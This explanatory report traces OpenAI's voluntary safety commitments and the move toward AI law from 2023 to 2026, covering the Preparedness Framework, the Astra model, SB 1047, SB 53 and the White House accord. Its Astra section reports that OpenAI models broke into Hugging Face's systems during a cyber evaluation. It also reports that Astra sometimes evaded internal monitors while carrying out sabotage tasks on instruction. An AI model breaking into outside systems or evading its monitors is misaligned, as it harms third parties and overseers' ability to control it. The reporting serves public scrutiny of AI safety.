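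### Makanju's statement on flexible commitments

Makanju gave OpenAI's statement in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. She called the commitments an important step toward wider use of safety practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year." She was "particularly glad" that they emphasised "refining approaches alongside the science."

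That emphasis comes from a clause near the top of the text, under which a company's approach to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future." A company that changes its approach only has to tell the public and give its reasons. There is a good argument for this flexibility, because the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was young in 2024 and a test that was informative one year could be useless the next. A fixed list might have required companies to keep using bad tests.

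The same clause makes the limits hard to enforce. A company whose new model is about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold, publish an explanation and release the model, and it would be difficult to show that the company had broken its commitment. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said the commitments "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures." His comment appeared in the same announcement as Makanju's, along with comments from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who said the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation," and IBM's Christina Montgomery, who praised "effective regulation."

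Makanju did not mention regulation. This omission is slightly stronger evidence of her views than her silence at the White House in July 2023, because others in the announcement, including an executive of another signatory, raised the subject. It is still weak evidence, because she was speaking for OpenAI in two short paragraphs, and four months earlier she had said at Davos that nobody should trust companies to regulate themselves.

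OpenAI's safety work was under scrutiny that week. Days before the summit, it had disbanded the Superalignment team, less than a year into a planned four. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. OpenAI (2024) responded indirectly in a post for the summit, saying, without naming the team, that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that investment in it "will only increase over time." Moving researchers to other teams need not reduce the amount of safety research, but OpenAI had promised the Bletchley summit a specific share of computing power for a specific team. It mentioned neither the share nor the team in its progress report of February 2025.

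### Access for government testers

Doubts about the promise on testing had already arisen by the Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, only Google DeepMind had provided access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement." In its *Fourth progress report* in May, the institute said it had tested one frontier model before its release, but did not name the model in that passage.

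Whether OpenAI had broken a promise depends on which promise is meant. The Bletchley statement was so loose that failing to give one institute access within six months did not break it, and it left the testing of American models mainly to the American government. Sunak's June 2023 announcement was more specific because it named OpenAI and Britain, but even "early or priority access" did not necessarily mean access before release. Still, Sunak had clearly led the public to expect more than OpenAI had delivered. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves."

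OpenAI's record then improved. It announced an agreement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute on 29 August 2024, and the American and British institutes evaluated its o1-preview and o1 models, according to the company's progress report. An OpenAI model was also among the 16 that the British institute tested in its first year, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). The British institute still had no statutory powers, so it depended on companies to volunteer.

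The collaboration went further in 2025, by which time both governments had renamed their institutes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the American body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. After the product's release, the testers found two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities and judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

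*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), gives a more dramatic account, in which the flaws would have let users develop biological weapons and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI's account supports neither claim. The company said that the reports led to various fixes and further training, but not that it had resolved every reported flaw before release. It also pointed out that the testers had information and access that an ordinary attacker would lack.

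Even on the more cautious account, this was much closer to what Sunak had promised at Bletchley than anything OpenAI had done by April 2024. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported a general retreat from safety commitments. That does not contradict this account, since OpenAI could keep cooperating with testers while weakening another promise.

### What a threshold triggered: the case of Astra

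OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version requires strong safeguards before release for a model with High capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well for one with Critical capability. The framework's most demanding test so far came in August 2026, with a model called Astra.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements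 and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, initially because of a security incident rather than the threshold. During a cybersecurity evaluation, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and later posts. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August under new safety requirements. It estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

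On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and the model found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. This shows why Makanju had wanted companies to be free to refine their methods, since a rule requiring the older test would have produced a perfect score that was hard to interpret.

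The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's release, train the model to refuse more harmful requests and add monitors that could stop a task. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

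OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The delays and the cost of monitoring show that the framework could make the company do things it had commercial reasons to avoid. But OpenAI defined the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it and judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and the Seoul commitments did not require any outsider to agree. Sunak, who had secured many of these voluntary promises, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in May 2026 that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework."

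OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reported that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect security restrictions but harder to monitor. It also reported that when testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

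## From voluntary commitments to law, August 2024 to December 2026

The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them. As a first step, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that turned some of the promised practices into reporting duties, but the order lasted less than 15 months.

### The executive order

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order applied mainly to companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold probably above every model then on sale. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected the model weights and the results of their red-teaming.

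OpenAI had already promised to red-team its models and guard their weights. Under the order it would also have to report on both to the government, but the Commerce Department gained no power to block a release.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never put the order's duties into a statute, so he could end them on his own. OpenAI's promises remained in place, and the company published a progress report on them in February 2025.

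### OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047

California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties, and allowed the attorney general to sue developers who broke the rules.

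This was milder in one respect than the licensing system Altman had proposed to the Senate in May 2023. A developer would have decided for itself whether a model was safe to release, without waiting for an agency's approval, and would have answered in court for a bad decision.

OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, partly because of national security, and that state rules could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

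Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* mentions a sympathetic reading that OpenAI objected to a state making the rules more than to the rules themselves. Kwon's letter supports this reading, but OpenAI's conduct in Washington over the next year does not, because the company did not respond to the veto by asking Congress to impose similar duties.

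Some OpenAI staff disagreed with the company. A former employee told Lapowsky that longtime staff members saw SB 1047 as fairly light-touch, and a group of them signed an open letter asking Newsom to approve it. Kwon had told employees they were free to sign.

OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed the bill before Lehane officially took over policy. Makanju therefore still ran the department at the time, but the timing does not show whether she argued for the company's position, argued against it or had any say. Lehane could still have played a part, because he had been at OpenAI in another job since early 2024.

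### Makanju after August 2024

News of Lehane's promotion came out on 30 August 2024. Tanna's *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* did not mention Makanju. The former employee later told Lapowsky that OpenAI had moved Makanju involuntarily to a less prominent role. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. Lapowsky connected the change to growing scrutiny of OpenAI, which made an experienced crisis manager useful, and did not report that Makanju's views on regulation played a part. This account rests on one anonymous source.

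In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor gave her next title as vice president of global impact. The podcast host Sinead Bovell still introduced her as vice president of global affairs in October 2025.

That interview is the best guide to her later views, though an imprecise one. Bovell (2025), summarizing it in *AI Is Moving Faster Than Governments Can Think*, reported that Makanju thought AI could be immensely beneficial but that this would not happen by default. They discussed the danger that unequal access would leave whole countries behind, which Makanju had also raised at Davos when arguing for a global agreement. Bovell titled one part of the conversation "Why Governments Must Act Before a Crisis" and did not connect that heading to any particular law. The heading fits what Makanju had said at Davos about the need for outside control, but it is Bovell's wording and does not show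 whether Makanju wanted governments to set binding rules, spend money on training or simply use the technology themselves.

In April 2026 Makanju moved to the OpenAI Foundation, the company's philanthropic arm, as head of AI for civil society and philanthropy. Taylor, who chairs its board, described the job as helping non-profits use AI to expand their work. OpenAI's positions on legislation in 2025 and 2026 therefore come from Lehane's department and Altman, and are not evidence of Makanju's views.

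### The retreat from licensing

The Trump administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan early in 2025, and OpenAI sent its proposals on 13 March (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI had already told California to leave AI safety to the federal government. It now proposed another voluntary arrangement, a partnership between the federal government and AI developers, along with relief from state AI laws.

Altman went further at a Senate hearing in May. When Ted Cruz asked what would happen if the United States copied Europe and required government approval in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous." Cruz had described a heavy-handed process, so Altman did not rule out a narrower licence, but he did not repeat his 2023 request for one.

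The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the Act, the European Commission was scheduled to gain the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

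OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that it was the first American company to sign the code. Signing added less to its obligations than a new commitment would have, because the law applied to it regardless. The code requires signatories to write a safety framework with risk thresholds, as companies had already agreed to do in Seoul. Voluntary practice thus helped fill in the details of the law but did not produce it, since the Commission had proposed the law two years before the White House commitments.

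### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models pass the same 10²⁶ threshold. Much of it restates what OpenAI and other companies had already promised:

| Voluntary practice | Duty under SB 53 |
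|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Reporting on each significant new model | Publish a report by the time of release, with a summary of the catastrophic risks assessed |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | Describe the protections in the framework |
| Sharing information about dangers with governments | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
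| Testing by outside experts | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved; no duty to hire an auditor |

The requirement to follow the framework matters most. If a company says it will not release a model above a certain level of risk and then releases one, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation under SB 53. Before 2026 the public could only complain. The company still chooses the level, and it may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul commitments gave companies almost the same freedom. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

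The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act contained a ban on unreasonably risky releases, like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the bill to make it substantially similar to SB 53, according to Lapowsky, and signed it in December 2025.

These two laws are the best evidence that voluntary commitments can lead to binding rules. Legislators could require safety frameworks because the companies had already written them, which made it hard to argue that the requirement was impractical. The laws also suggest that this route has limits, because the practices that became duties were mostly disclosures that the largest companies could make at little extra cost, while proposals that would have required more of them, such as outside audits, were dropped.

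Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" both laws. OpenAI's critics describe the campaign differently. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreements were voluntary, so a voluntary commitment could have excused a company from the law.

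Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that backed SB 53, accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate the bill's advocates. The company had sent him a subpoena that covered his communications about the bill, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Calvin wrote that he "laughed out loud" when he saw Lehane's claim that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53." OpenAI called the subpoenas routine and told Lapowsky that its lawyers, not Lehane, were responsible for them.

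The first target of the political fund Leading the Future was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who led the effort to pass the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the fund's main donors, and Lapowsky reports that Lehane had helped shape it. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) replied that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that the company had given no money to such funds and did not direct this one.

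Both accounts can be largely true because they describe different times. Lehane praised Hochul's decision to bring the RAISE Act into line with California's law after she had signed the rewritten version, and OpenAI's 2026 policy agenda endorsed laws that had already been enacted. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reported that the company had "successfully influenced" both laws. OpenAI's support for the resulting laws is weak evidence that it would have supported stricter ones.

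Under the strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism," large states adopt similar rules, which become a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually writes them into federal law. OpenAI added in its June agenda that a comprehensive federal law should then override state laws on the same risks.

### "More than voluntary commitments"

Lehane's post of 9 September 2026 was OpenAI's clearest call for binding rules since the 2023 Senate testimony. It appeared six days after the release of Astra and weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Lehane argued that AI was already speeding up research on its own successors and that this "demands more than voluntary commitments." He acknowledged that frontier developers "largely set their own rules."

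OpenAI wanted Congress to make several things mandatory:

- common tests and independent assessments of the most capable models
- stronger cybersecurity
- reports of serious incidents
- monitoring for models that pursue goals in ways their developers did not intend
- prompt notice to any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing

The rules would apply only to the "handful" of well-funded companies at the frontier. Lehane also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose a licence or specify who could order a company to stop.

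He also endorsed four California bills that were awaiting Newsom's decision. One would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, and Lehane said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

SB 1047 had included both mandatory outside assessment and incident reporting. Tech Policy Press had already noticed the resemblance in an earlier set of OpenAI proposals, which called for auditing and incident reporting less than two years after the company lobbied for the veto. OpenAI's explanation, that the models had changed, is reasonable, because Astra could do things in 2026 that no model could do in 2024. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute offers a less flattering explanation. She said public fear has made it untenable for technology executives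 to oppose all regulation, so the next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat." OpenAI would make the same statements under either explanation, so the two could be distinguished only if Congress offered a strict bill and the company had to take a side.

For a few days that seemed possible. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), published the day after Lehane's post, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). OpenAI already favoured overriding state laws, but the power to block a model went beyond anything Lehane had requested in his post and came close to what Altman had proposed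 in 2023.

The effort stalled almost at once. By 16 September the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut," according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, then tried to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The Senate blocked it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September Everett and Gold wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that senators might not even manage to introduce the bipartisan bill before the election. A Republican objection also stopped a safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, as Belmore reported on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*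 (2026).

### The White House accord and the embedded assessors

On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported the stalemate, Trump and six technology companies signed a new voluntary agreement at the White House. Brockman signed for OpenAI. The other companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

The accord's four steps for companies included putting "robust internal controls" in place, having an independent external auditor assess whether these worked and setting up a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding." The auditor was an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had not provided for one. The accord was more tentative than the 2023 text about legislation, stating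 only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into laws over time.

Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. The accord does not prevent Congress from acting, and legislators could copy a working system of audits, as California's did with safety frameworks. But the accord also gives opponents of a law a reason to wait.

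On 12 September, after Anthropic announced a similar plan, Altman made a separate promise that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The assessors have different assignments. Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to control them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which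 studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

This is far more access than the government testers had in 2024, but less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

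The publication rules are better than the access. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

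It would have been too soon to judge any of this a week after the accord was signed, but researchers had already proposed a standard. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Apollo's two planned reports in four months could meet the reporting standard. A series of pilots lasting weeks or months is not continuous unless OpenAI renews them.

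OpenAI presented the programme as a way of fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz thought this plausible, but pointed out that the company had not mentioned Altman's stronger pledge.

Deadlines for the accord were set on 3 December. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary. Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the companies had set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.
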